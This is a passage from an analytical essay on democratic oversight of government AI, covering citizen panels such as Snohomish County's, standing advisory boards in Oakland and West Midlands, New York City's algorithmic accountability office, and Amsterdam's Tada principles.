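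Acceptance can also be worth very little. Measured by recommendations accepted, the 2017 Robodebt report was a complete success.

Ombudspersons rely heavily on publicity because their recommendations have no legal force. Anjinho has said of the Commission's delays in releasing documents that she will "put the issue in the public eye" and consider an own-initiative inquiry if nothing improves. Publicity works best when journalists and politicians take up the story, as they eventually did with the Dutch families.

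The case for giving ombudspersons only the power to recommend is that agencies will be more open with an office that can't punish them. In a letter about the Polish company, Anjinho promised not to pass on anything the agency considered confidential without its consent, and an agency may hand over more on those terms than it would to a court. That is plausible for a careless agency, but the Australian departments misled an office that could only make recommendations, when a frank answer might have ended the scheme.

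## What do citizen panels add, and should they decide or advise?

An ombudsperson can tell a city to apologise to someone whose payment its software delayed, but has no special right to say how much delay honest people should put up with. Residents could answer that question if given time to study it, and governments have tried several ways of asking them.

A citizen panel drawn by lot disbands after it reports, while a standing advisory board continues. A client council, such as Amsterdam's council of welfare clients, consists of people who use one service. Welfare clients know what a stopped payment is like, and a lottery can easily miss them. If 5% of residents receive a benefit, a panel of 29 would include one or two recipients on average, and none in more than a fifth of draws.

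Some bodies combine residents drawn by lot with appointed members. The Conseil de Développement de la Métropole du Grand Paris advises the metropolitan authority and has studied AI since 2024. It has 72 residents drawn by lot from volunteers and 48 members appointed by the authority's president. All 120 are unpaid.

### Three weekends in Snohomish County

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held a citizen panel on its use of AI in the spring of 2026. Public radio had reported that staff in nearby cities were using ChatGPT to write speeches, draft policy and answer residents' emails. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes each step of the panel.

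Civic Genius, the National Civic League programme that organised the assembly, posted 15,000 letters to random addresses. It then used software to select a group from those who replied, to match the county's population. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, the organisers also hand-delivered about 250 invitations to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for citizens' assemblies, wrote that page with the help of AI.

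Quotas can correct for age, sex or place of residence, but not for willingness to take part. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* reports that 376 of the 5,000 people invited to join a panel in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia applied, or 7.5%. The rest may differ from them in ways that nobody recorded. Snohomish offered panelists childcare and $500, which for roughly 40 hours of work comes to $12.50 an hour, less than Washington's minimum wage.

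It isn't clear how many people served. KNKX reports 29, while the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says 40 residents began work in May. If both are right, more than a quarter dropped out.

The panel's members heard from university researchers, company executives and a former prime minister of Norway. They also saw a list of AI tools the county already used, including Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates, and software that suggests questions to 911 operators. Some were annoyed that the county had gone ahead without them. No county employee spoke to the panel. The county executive's office said it had kept staff away to protect the panel's independence, though councilmember Nate Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department. I think this was a mistake, because staff can answer questions without running the meeting, and the members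 had to write rules for people they had no chance to question.

Facilitators split panel members into small groups and had them act out scenes, such as a 911 caller with a heart attack arguing with an automated operator. People wrote proposals on the walls, and others commented on sticky notes. Facilitators limited discussion to matters the county controls. One member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that the facilitators brushed aside concerns about the environmental impact of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations on the subject, which the organisers eventually agreed to print as an appendix.

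Members voted anonymously by phone, and 35 recommendations reached the 80% needed to pass. These included requiring staff to disclose when AI has helped to answer a resident's email, having humans make all final decisions, and creating an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees to classify systems by risk and plan their audits. The report listed proposals with between 50% and 80% of the vote as having "broad support".

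A statement that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, not to replace a whole department, got 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, that is 23 votes, one short.

With a panel this small, passing a high threshold is stronger evidence of public support than missing it is of public opposition. If half the county's residents would back a proposal after the same three weekends, a random panel of 29 would give it the necessary 24 votes only about three times in 10,000. But if 80% would back it, the panel would still fall short more than half the time. So the 35 recommendations probably have wide support among people who have studied the question, but a proposal that failed may have had wide support too. These calculations assume that members vote independently and that people who accepted the invitation think like those who didn't, and neither is quite true.

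Members presented the report to the county council on 8 July, and *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported the council's recognition of their work the following week. The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) had described a more demanding final step, in which the council would hold public hearings and then explain which proposals it would and wouldn't adopt, and why. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the notice for a November event with two of the councilmembers, lists what the panel approved but no recommendation that the council has adopted.

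### An error rate of 15%

One group in Snohomish proposed that the county stop using an AI system if an audit finds an error rate above 15%. Others wanted 5%. The members had no technical training, but they readily proposed the kind of limit described as missing in earlier sections.

They would still need help defining the error rate. In the example of the city with 1,000 benefit applications, the narrow threshold wrongly flagged 65 people and missed 15 errors, so it got 80 cases wrong, or 8%. It would pass the 15% test and fail the 5% one. But 65 of its 100 flags were wrong, and measured that way, at 65%, it would fail both. The two camps in Snohomish could have agreed on a number and later found that they had meant different things by it. A panel with an analyst could settle the definition in an afternoon.

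### What became of the recommendations

The best-known citizen panel of recent years dealt with climate policy. In 2019 the French government asked 150 people drawn by lot how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 while respecting social justice. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) uses the panel as a model for decisions about AI. The members split into five working groups and wrote 149 proposals, with drafting help from lawyers and technical experts. Some members felt that the experts were steering them. Activists lobbied members near the venue, and members had little time to read the more than 1,000 suggestions sent in online.

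President Macron had promised that the proposals would go "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations. The government's 2021 climate law adopted some of them but weakened several of the most important. When the members met again that year to judge the response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. The exercise cost more than €5 million.

Brazil tried to involve the public in its AI law without choosing anyone by lot. A commission held hearings and seminars for about 240 days from March 2022, and a Senate committee later worked 85 amendments into the bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024. Ter-Minassian regrets that there was no citizen panel and notes that it isn't clear whether public contributions changed any provision. Hearings also attract people who already follow an issue or have something to gain. The French panel, chosen by lot, gave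 advice that was better informed and easier to trace, but most of its proposals still didn't become law in the form its members had asked for.

Panels on government use of AI have mostly been smaller and cheaper than the French one.

| Panel | Members | Time | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool City Region, 2025 | 59 | Four days and an online warm-up | Charter of 11 principles | Several public bodies signed |
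| North Rhine-Westphalia, 2026 | 78 | Eight days | Proposals on AI and care in old age | Parliament to debate them and refer them to a committee |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 or 40 | Three weekends | 35 recommendations | Council expected to give reasons for its choices |

The Liverpool charter has no legal force, and its principles "do not supersede legal responsibilities" (Civic Data Cooperative, *The Liverpool City Region Community Charter on Data and AI*, 2025). Organisations in the region are supposed to use it when they plan and evaluate projects. An evaluation published by the Civic Data Cooperative (2025) calls the assembly "very successful", based largely on how it ran and how confident members were in the result. The Cooperative's *Launching LCR Data and AI Charter* lists the first signatories as the National Health Service, a research centre at the University of Liverpool and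 an office of the regional authority. All three belong to organisations that had convened the assembly, so their signatures don't show that the charter persuaded anyone new.

Montpellier, in the south of France, tied its panel to an upcoming decision. *Encadrer le développement de l’intelligence artificielle* (Métropole de Montpellier, 2023) announced that the panel would begin that November, with guarantors to keep the debates impartial, and that its opinion would go to elected members and feed into a strategy for the council to vote on. In their opinion (Métropole de Montpellier, 2024), the members set conditions for public AI and asked the authority not to follow fashion. The strategy's editorial (Métropole de Montpellier, 2025) credits the panel as an example of working with residents. This credit from a politician is weak evidence that the panel influenced the strategy, but the panel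 was well timed because it reported before the authority had a strategy to defend.

Whoever writes the question also has a lot of influence. The parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia asked how digital progress and AI can support a self-determined life in old age, which assumes they can. The panel proposed widespread use of robots in nursing homes and a chatbot for all questions about care, though it also wanted local contact persons such as neighbourhood nurses. The Norwegian Board of Technology, which advises Norway's parliament and government, gave 26 randomly selected people three imaginary services to discuss, one of which used predictions about young people to decide where to intervene. The participants were positive about AI in general, but they advised the authorities to be cautious with prediction and to start where the consequences are small. If the board had asked them only about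 chatbots, they would have had no reason to mention prediction.

In a talk about AI companies, Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, asked whether panels that an organisation commissions to govern itself are real oversight or a sophisticated search for legitimacy. *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, from demnext, summarises the talk. Her question also applies to governments, which commission panels on their own AI. A panel could guard against being used for legitimacy by adding its own questions, as Rhodes and her colleagues eventually did.

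### Boards that stay

Software can change after a citizen panel disbands, so lawmakers who want continuing advice usually appoint a board. Britain's Government Digital Service, for example, has a panel of experts on responsible AI that first met in March 2026. Its chair, Tennison, describes it in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) as a pilot that already gives early advice to projects such as AI tutoring for pupils.

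In 2019 West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set up an ethics committee of independent members to examine projects from the force's data laboratory. The committee publishes its papers and minutes. Its members can support a project, ask for changes, send it back for more information or advise against it, but the chief constable makes the decision.

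The committee pressed the laboratory for more explanation of a model that scored known offenders by the harm they might cause. In 2020 it unanimously refused to support a proposal for another model as it stood, *WIRED* reported at the time. That model came from a project that the Home Office funded and the force led, and was meant to predict who would commit violence with a gun or knife within two years. Its developers had claimed accuracy of up to 75% for the West Midlands, but the figure fell below 20% when they corrected a coding error. The police never used the model in operations.

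It's hard to say how much the committee contributed to that, since few forces would want a model that is wrong four times in five. The committee did make the reasons public. Its minutes record what members advised, but they are a poor guide to whether officers complied when using the tools that went ahead.

A committee that reviews projects can also miss an officer's use of a chatbot, which doesn't need a data laboratory to propose it. In January 2026 the chief constable admitted that the intelligence behind a ban on visiting football fans included a match that had never been played, and that Microsoft Copilot had supplied this false item. He had earlier denied to MPs that AI was involved, and he retired within days of the admission.

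Oakland, California, created its Privacy Advisory Commission, a board of residents, in 2016 after a dispute over a plan to link surveillance feeds across the city. Under a 2018 ordinance, a department that wants surveillance technology must first write an impact report and a use policy, which the commission reviews in public before making a recommendation. The city council then votes, and the department must report every year on how it uses the technology. This is the procedure Green admired in Cambridge, with the residents' review added before the vote.

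With the commission's support, the council banned facial recognition by city departments in 2019 and predictive policing soon afterwards. But in 2021 the commission's chair sued the city over how the police handled licence plate records. In late 2025 the commission advised against a contract with Flock Safety for a larger network of plate-reading cameras, and the council approved it by seven votes to one. An advisory board must expect to be overruled sometimes, but the councillors had to vote in public, knowing the commission's objections, and voters can hold the seven who approved the contract responsible.

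San Diego's board had influence for a shorter time. The city had installed thousands of streetlights with cameras, supposedly to study traffic, and residents learned only later that the police were using the footage. In 2022 the council responded with an ordinance much like Oakland's and a Privacy Advisory Board. In 2023 the police asked for cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights. The board recommended rejecting the plan, but the council approved it. After city departments complained about the number of technologies waiting for review, the council amended the ordinance so that fewer needed one. The backlog was a real problem, because the first version covered many harmless tools. But a council that ignores a board's advice can still face questions about it, whereas narrowing the board's remit may mean the board gives no advice at all on the technologies removed.

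### Can a panel bind people who weren't in the room?

Because a council can overrule a board or shelve a panel's report, some people want the panel to have the final say. Pettit's suggestion of polling a random sample of people after they have studied a question is a step toward that. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) against giving panels the final say.

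A citizen panel starts out resembling the population, but its members then hear evidence, argue and change their minds, as intended. By the end they no longer think like the rest of the public, who have heard none of the evidence or arguments. If the panel's verdict is binding, everyone else must obey a decision that they may disagree with and that nobody has persuaded them to accept. They also can't vote the members out. Lafont calls this blind deference and thinks it incompatible with self-government. People outside the panel can't assume that they would have reached the same verdict either, because a member who shares their age, sex and postcode may want the county to use AI quite differently.

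Hillary Moralez, one of the Snohomish members, arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI altogether. After three weekends she thought that this was "completely not an option" and saw a use for AI in translation. If the panel's decision were binding, a neighbour who shared Moralez's original opinion but never got an invitation letter would have to take the result on trust, without having gone through the discussions that led to it.

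Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who defends selection by lot, replies in *Open Democracy* (2020) that people already defer to legislators all the time, on laws they haven't read and would often dislike. She adds that elections favour people with money, contacts and confidence, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance of holding power and rotation limits how long they hold it. She would also let people who weren't selected follow the process, put issues on the agenda and, in some cases, force a referendum.

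This reply works against anyone who thinks elections solve the problem of deference, but it is weaker against Lafont's main point. Voters who regret deferring to a legislature can at least punish it, but they can't punish a panel that has disbanded. Landemore's strongest safeguard is the referendum, which returns the decision to people who weren't on the panel.

Lafont would keep panels, but she thinks they should feed public debate, for example by showing that informed citizens object to a law most people haven't noticed. Risk scores seem a good subject for such panels, since hardly anyone has noticed them.

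The 80% rule also weakens her objection a little. A neighbour who knows that a bare majority of the panel backed a rule can't guess which side she would have taken. If four in five backed it, she has a better reason to think she would have agreed, though she would still be guessing.

### How much power to hand over

Deciding and advising are two points on a longer scale. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out six levels of power that an authority can pass to a democratic process, modeled on the way engineers grade self-driving cars. The paper's example is a set of rules on persuasion by AI. The table applies the levels to a benefits office.

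| Level | Who decides | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The authority alone | Officials set the threshold |
| L1 | The authority, after a panel has informed it | A panel asks for fewer needless checks, and officials interpret that |
| L2 | The panel, unless the authority amends or vetoes by a fixed procedure | "Flag at most one sound application in ten" takes effect unless the council votes it down |
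| L3 | The panel, within what is lawful and feasible | The council can't vote it down |
| L4 | The panel, which also meets automatically on a set condition | A new panel meets whenever the city replaces its model |
| L5 | Democratic bodies, which also decide when and how panels meet | Residents' bodies can change the condition itself |

Liverpool, Montpellier, North Rhine-Westphalia and Snohomish belong at L1. Macron's promise came close to L2, since the members wrote finished proposals that parliament or the voters could still have refused, but the actual process was L1. I would put Brazil's hearings at L0, because Ovadya and colleagues require some equality among participants at an essential stage, and nobody at a hearing has an equal share in the decision.

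Binding citizen panels on government AI so far exist mainly as a proposal. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) goes further than Frazier's proposal with Reddie for a panel to help score language models. It proposes a council of 100 people, drawn by lot for two-year terms, that would choose three "constitutions", the documents that describe how a model should behave. Federal agencies could buy only models that follow one of the three. The council would be at least L3, and close to L4 because each new council could replace the last one's choices. Companies could still refuse to follow any of the constitutions and give up the federal contracts.

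Standing boards are harder to place on the scale. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for its rulings on individual posts on the company's platforms, but note that Meta did not design the board to be representative. The scale measures power, and a separate list of qualities covers whether members are representative, well informed and able to deliberate. West Midlands is at L1 for power, and its members are chosen for their knowledge. In Oakland, the law triggers the review automatically, as at L4, but the advice is not binding, as at L1.

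I think Oakland's combination is better than its place on the scale suggests. The scale treats the authority that gives up power as one that nobody checks. That is fair for a company, but voters choose a county council and can replace it, so moving up the scale transfers power from one democratic body to another. L2 seems the best place for a city to stop. A panel would write a limit precise enough to test, and it would take effect on a fixed date unless the councillors voted in public to change it and gave their reasons. The neighbour whom nobody persuaded would keep her vote, and the council couldn't simply ignore the report.

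The case for going to L3 is strongest where councillors would be ruling on their own conduct. Snohomish's panel wanted staff to disclose when AI has helped write a reply to a resident. If such a rule also covered councillors' own letters, they would have a reason to vote it down.

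## What powers does an independent overseer need?

A citizen panel can write a limit such as "flag at most one in ten valid applications", but it disbands before the software runs. A permanent body has to measure the result and act if the city breaks the limit. Its ability to do so depends on six choices that legislators make when they set it up.

### Six choices

The rules on dismissing an overseer matter more to her independence than who appoints her, though arguments about independence usually concern appointment. An overseer can safely criticise the mayor who appointed her if he can't remove her, but one elected by a whole council will be careful if a simple majority can vote her out at any time. Under EU data protection law, a government can dismiss a member of the data protection authority only for serious misconduct or because the member no longer meets the conditions for the job.

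A government can also weaken an overseer by limiting its resources. It rarely needs to cut the budget openly, because it can leave posts vacant or add duties without adding staff. A separate budget that the legislature votes on at least makes cuts visible.

The third choice is what access to grant. The overseer needs the list of systems, the records and the model itself, and suppliers should have the same duty as agencies to hand these over. Both should face a penalty for refusing, and for misleading the overseer as Australian departments did over Robodebt.

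Officials in that case also influenced the wording of the Ombudsman's report, so an overseer's right to publish should include control over the text and the date. The agency should still be able to correct errors and have its reply printed in full. Any exception for trade secrets should be narrow, or suppliers will in effect decide what the public learns.

The fifth choice is how much power the overseer has over the system itself. An overseer may only be able to object in public, or it may be able to delay a launch for a fixed period, order a correction or shut the system down.

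Finally, somebody has to check later whether the agency did what it promised. Audit offices often do this themselves. A panel can't do it after disbanding, so a named body needs to report by a set date on what the agency did about the panel's recommendations.

Countries differ on all six, and the table gives only the most common arrangements. The column on data protection authorities follows EU law.

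| | Audit institution | Ombudsperson | Citizen panel | Data protection authority | Specialised office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Usually parliament, with a fixed term | Usually parliament, with a fixed term | Lottery; disbands after reporting | Parliament, government or head of state; dismissal on narrow grounds | Usually the executive for both |
| Money | Own budget | Own budget | Paid by the government that convenes it | Own public budget | Often part of a ministry's or city's budget |
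| Access | Records of public bodies, rarely suppliers' | Records of public bodies | What organisers and speakers provide | Any information it needs, from agencies and suppliers | Depends on its founding law |
| Publishing | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually through the organisers | Yes | Depends on its founding law |
| Stopping a system | No | No | No | Can ban the use of personal data | Sometimes |
| Follow-up | Checks its own recommendations | Checks replies to its own recommendations | Usually none | Can fine those who ignore it | Varies |

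The data protection authority has the strongest powers here, because the EU set them out in a regulation that national governments can't weaken. But it oversees only the use of personal data, so it can do little about a chatbot that gives everyone the wrong opening hours or a system that wastes public money. A specialised office could cover these problems, though it often starts out as part of the government it oversees.

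### New York City's missing list

In December 2017 the New York City Council voted to create a task force on automated decision systems, meaning software that agencies use to make or support decisions. James Vacca, the councilman behind the law, had first wanted agencies to publish their source code but had to settle for much less. *Local Law No. 49 of 2018* exempted, in its closing clause, information whose disclosure would reveal proprietary information, interfere with police operations or compromise public safety.

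The task force needed to know which systems the city used, but it never got a full list. *The Verge* reported in April 2019, in an article copied on techyes, that the city might never produce one. A member told the reporter that she wouldn't have joined if she had known it was "just a formal sort of an exercise". The chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, said some dissent was natural. He also ran the Mayor's Office of Operations, so the person best placed to demand the list worked for the administration under study. The AI Now Institute, a research group, compiled its own examples from systems the city had publicly acknowledged, including ones that assign pupils to schools and prioritize building inspections.

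According to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*, the task force took almost a year to hold its first public meeting and 18 months to report. On its advice, Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer. He did so on his own authority, so his successor, Eric Adams, could abolish the post on his. Adams cut it in 2022 and gave its duties to his new Office of Technology and Innovation.

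The council eventually got a list by requiring one by law. Under the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 35 of 2022* (2022), agencies must report every year on the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect the public. Eleven agencies reported 31 tools for 2022, and Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) gives 86 tools at 19 agencies for 2025. Some of the increase may come from better reporting.

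Agencies still decide for themselves whether a tool meets the legal definition, which leaves out tools that concern only internal management. They may also withhold information that could endanger safety or interfere with an investigation. The technology office, which compiles the list, had one staff member dedicated to the work, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI staffing for Local Law 35 and AI initiatives* (2024).

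Adams also published an AI Action Plan in 2023 with 37 goals. His technology office later said it had "addressed" 35 of them, but City & State could not establish which ones it had finished. Agencies were free to ignore the plan's guidance. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the council's technology committee, called it "Words on a page". The technology office replied that it had convened experts, published guidance and held public listening sessions.

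### The Office of Algorithmic Accountability

On 25 November 2025 the council unanimously passed three bills that Gutiérrez and her colleague Julie Menin had sponsored. All three later became law.

- Local Law 188 creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), a summary of the version that passed, lists its duties. The office analyses agencies' tools, assesses their risks before use, takes complaints and comments from the public, carries out "corrective action" and reports a summary of its assessments to the council and the mayor.
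- Local Law 193 has the office set basic standards for agencies that develop, buy or use AI that affects the public.
- Local Law 195 has it publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before use.

Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, had told the council in October that the bills needed amending because they didn't say what the standards should be or set specific audit criteria. The office will therefore write many of the rules it applies, perhaps including how many people a system may wrongly flag.

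In a statement, the New York City Council called the office "independent" and promised that it would "audit, monitor, and regulate" agencies' tools. The bill's first draft, *Int. No. 199*, gave the office less independence and power. The technology commissioner would set up the office, and the mayor would appoint its director. The draft set no fixed term or grounds for dismissal, and required only that the mayor replace a departed director within 90 days. The mayor could also give the director extra duties. The office would analyse the data and tools that agencies "provided", but could not demand others.

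The final version renamed the office and added corrective action. The council's summaries of that version list no fixed term for the director and no protection against dismissal. If the draft's terms on appointment were kept, the mayor can both appoint and remove the director who checks the mayor's agencies.

Later events also cast doubt on the office's independence. It was due to be set up by June 2026. *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (McDonough, 2026) reported in July that the new city budget had $1.4 million for six employees but that there was no sign of the office. City Hall said that month that it was moving ahead, but in August City & State reported that it had announced nothing more about the office's work or plans.

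There is no evidence that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, wants to abolish the office, and Gutiérrez has said that her talks with his advisers encouraged her. His administration may be slow because it is new. But it missed a legal deadline without having to make and defend a public decision, and an independent overseer should be protected from a slow mayor as well as a hostile one. For now, the office looks more like an internal controller that has to report publicly than an independent overseer.

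Alex Foard, an official at the technology office, told councillors that the 2024 draft might unintentionally dismantle the office's existing work on AI risk, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199 Office of Algorithmic Data Integrity* (2024). He also warned that the new body would take over some of the powers of the city's Commission on Human Rights. The first complaint is predictable from an agency about to lose authority. The second is more serious, because a person whom a score singles out by nationality could go to either body, and each might assume that the other was handling the case.

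### How Europe divides the work

The EU's AI Act divides among several bodies the powers that New York put in one office. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 77 lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, request any documents the Act requires people to keep about listed high-risk systems, if they need them to do their job. The list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits.

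If parents complain to an equality body that a benefits model singles out foreigners, the body can request the documentation, which should describe the training data and how the developer tested the model. If the documentation doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law, the body can ask the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, to organise a technical test. Parents in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal had no one with such powers on their side when the tax office denied selecting people by nationality.

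The equality body can't order anything under the Act, but the market surveillance authority can order a company to correct or withdraw a system. It also has access to the training data and can obtain the source code if other tests aren't enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that rights bodies should get their documents through this authority instead of asking for them directly. Companies would face fewer duplicate requests, but rights bodies would depend on another authority's cooperation.

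Article 77 also depends on when the rest of the Act takes effect, because a rights body may have little to request until developers have to write the documentation. The duties for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for some systems. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The closed drafting of those standards led to a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Under the 2024 text, public authorities' existing systems have until August 2030 to comply.

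Data protection law applies in the meantime, and the Netherlands has built on it. In January 2023 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), also became the coordinator of algorithm supervision. It collects warnings from other regulators, publishes regular reports on the risks of AI and tries to get regulators to interpret the rules consistently. The government gave it €1 million for this work in 2023 and planned to raise that to €3.6 million by 2026.

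The new role didn't let the AP give orders to other regulators or ban an algorithm outright. The AP's binding powers come from data protection law, which it used in 2021 to fine the tax office €2.75 million over how the office handled data on childcare claimants' nationality. Because one part of the state paid the fine to another, the published finding probably hurt more than the money. In 2024 the AP and the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure recommended that the AP also supervise most of the listed high-risk systems under the AI Act. That would let a single authority see a system's documents, test it and order its withdrawal.

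### Should the overseer be able to stop a system?

New York's record is a good argument for letting an overseer stop a system. The city's risk assessments were still voluntary three years after the State Comptroller's audit, and a city agency that expects no consequences can keep using a system while it drafts a reply. The US Internal Revenue Service also kept using high-impact systems after the deadline for their safeguards, although the rules required agencies to stop using them. Harm can also be quick, and a report that arrives two years after an agency cuts off payments is little use to someone who can't pay the rent.

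But an overseer that can shut a system down may end up helping to run it. When the bills passed, John Paul Farmer, New York's chief technology officer under de Blasio, asked whether the new office would be part of "key decision making and approval processes", and whether its reviews would be fast enough for agencies and flexible enough to allow testing. These are sensible questions, but the more closely the office fits into an agency's schedule, the more the agency's decisions become the office's own.

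Suppose the office assesses the city's benefits model before launch and accepts the wide threshold, which flags 255 sound applications. If one of those 255 applicants complains a year later, the office has to investigate a decision it approved, and the agency will reply that the office cleared the system. Australian ministers defended Robodebt in much the same way by citing an ombudsperson's report, even though that office had not approved the scheme. GAO's standards for American government auditors treat reviewing one's own work and taking over management's decisions as threats to independence.

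Both sides are partly right because they have different powers in mind. An overseer becomes a co-manager mainly by approving systems in advance and advising on their design, while stopping a system that has broken a rule is closer to what a court does.

Norway provides an example, though the software wasn't AI. In April 2020 its public health institute launched Smittestopp, an app that tracked people's movements to trace coronavirus infections. In June the data protection authority announced that it would temporarily ban the app from processing personal data, saying the intrusion was out of proportion to the benefit. The institute disagreed, but it stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. That December it released a different app that didn't collect people's locations. The authority had said what was wrong and left the institute to decide what to build instead. This is a single case,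 and the app was doing little good when it stopped because infections were low.

Stopping a benefits model also lets more errors through. Under the narrow threshold, the city's model finds 35 of 50 serious errors with 100 checks, while 100 random checks would find about five. An overseer who switches the model off accepts this to spare honest people a wait. Like the control body that Bogiatzis-Gibbons imagined, she can justify that choice if the city has broken a limit that the council set. Otherwise, a public report would be better.

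A workable rule would let the overseer suspend a system for a fixed period, such as 60 days, when the system breaks a published limit or the agency refuses access. Refusal is included because the overseer needs the agency's figures to show that a limit has been broken, and an agency could otherwise avoid suspension by withholding them. The agency would decide how to repair the system. The council could lift the suspension early, but only by a public vote.

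New York's office doesn't fit this model neatly, since it has to write standards, assess tools before use, investigate complaints and correct what goes wrong. Advance assessments are worth having because they catch problems before anyone is hurt, and the workload looks manageable. The city's list grew by 55 tools in three years, or about 18 a year, so six employees would each assess about three new tools a year. They would also have to handle 86 existing tools and the public's complaints.

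But someone outside the office should judge the assessments. The state and city comptrollers already audit the city's agencies, and they could regularly choose some of the tools the office has cleared and retest them. They can't stop a system, so they would have no approval of their own to defend.

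## How can a city state the values its AI should follow?

A city has to state what it wants to protect before it can set limits on its AI systems, and an overseer can't suspend a system for breaking a limit that nobody has published. Professionals and residents can write a manifesto together, a city government can write a vision after talking to residents, or a panel of residents can write a charter. A standing group of residents can also keep a value register, a dated municipal record of the values agreed for AI systems that shows which ones the city can measure and which remain disputed.

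| | Who speaks | What text results | Who can change it | What happens to a disputed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto (Tada, Amsterdam, 2017) | Professionals, organisations and some residents | Six principles | Nobody in particular | Both sides can accept the wording |
| Vision (Amsterdam, 2024) | Residents talk, the city writes | Three principles, each with a list of commitments | The city government | The city leaves it to later dialogue |
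| Charter (Camden, 2022) | A panel of residents | A list of principles on data | The council, after a review | The panel agrees on a wording that a review can reopen |
| Value register (proposed, Montréal) | A standing group of residents | A definition and a status for each value | The group | The group marks it as contested, which limits how the city may use the system |

### Tada's six principles

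The Amsterdam Economic Board, which brings together companies, public bodies and research institutions in the region, started the manifesto known as Tada. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Amsterdam aims to set an example in responsible data use* (2017) announced its launch for 31 October 2017. Waag's *Tada data manifest*, from a research institute that helped to initiate it, gives the six principles:

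- Inclusive: the digital city takes account of differences between people and groups "without losing sight of equality".
- Control: people stay in control of their data.
- Human scale: data and algorithms don't have the last word, and people have a right to be digitally forgotten.
- Legitimate and monitored: residents have control over the design of the digital city, while government, companies and civil society monitor its social consequences.
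- Open and transparent: the public can learn what data others collect, for what purpose and with what results.
- From everyone, for everyone: data generated from the city is held in common, and everyone can use it.

Accounts differ on who wrote the Tada values. Waag credits a broad coalition of citizens and organisations, while Amsterdam Smart City's *Tada* mentions 60 experts, organisations, politicians and businesses. According to Amsterdam Economic Board's *Manifesto Tada*, over a thousand people and organisations have signed the manifesto, but signing it in support does not mean they helped write it.

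In the example of the city with 1,000 benefit applications, the transparency principle would stop the city from keeping its risk score secret. But none of the six principles determines whether the council should choose the narrow threshold, which wrongly flags 65 people, or the wide one, which wrongly flags 255. Staff check every flagged application under both, so the algorithm never makes the final decision. The principles can also conflict. One makes data on how people move through a square available for everyone to use, while another leaves it under the control of the people it describes.

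Residents who disagree about such cases can therefore all sign. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Future plans for Tada*, an interview from January 2021, describes this breadth as the manifesto's strength and the principles as abstract. Four parties had made Tada the basis of the city's digital policy in their 2018 coalition agreement. Yet Aik van Eemeren, from the city's technology office, said in the interview that nobody could cross Amsterdam anonymously and that the number of cameras was growing every day. Willem Koeman of the Board said purchasers hesitate because their organisation has to pay for a responsible product that may require new systems and training without being cheaper or faster.

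The best example from the interview is a crowd monitor at the Marineterrein, a former navy yard. The system blurs people in the camera images, and its operators use the footage only for counting and then delete it. Anyone with access could check whether these rules are followed, but the people who built the monitor had to come up with them by working out what the principles meant in that case.

Nobody has clear authority to amend Tada. Van Eemeren said that it "lacks ownership" because anyone could join its platform. The coalition agreement gave the principles political force, but the next coalition was free to drop them.

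### Amsterdam's Vision on AI

The next administration kept Tada's values and adopted them for AI in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Amsterdamse Visie op AI* (November 2024). The foreword is by Alexander Scholtes, the alderperson for digital affairs. The document records no council vote, so its authority seems to come from the executive.

The city had held dialogues with residents in several districts, experts, its own staff and a final-year primary school class. It used a method called Socratic Design, in which the participants' own questions guide the conversation. In an interview with openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, an organiser said the aim was to make people "more the owner of the process".

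The dialogues did influence the text. In all of them, residents felt that something gets lost when technology takes over people's tasks, and they found AI convincing only when it worked alongside experts. The city responded with a principle that AI needs an "expert in the loop" where the context calls for one, so an official can decide that no expert is needed without breaking a rule. The city says its three main principles (people at the centre, reliability and readiness for the future) also came out of the dialogues, but they match the values in its existing digital agenda, which makes it hard to tell whether residents would have chosen different ones.

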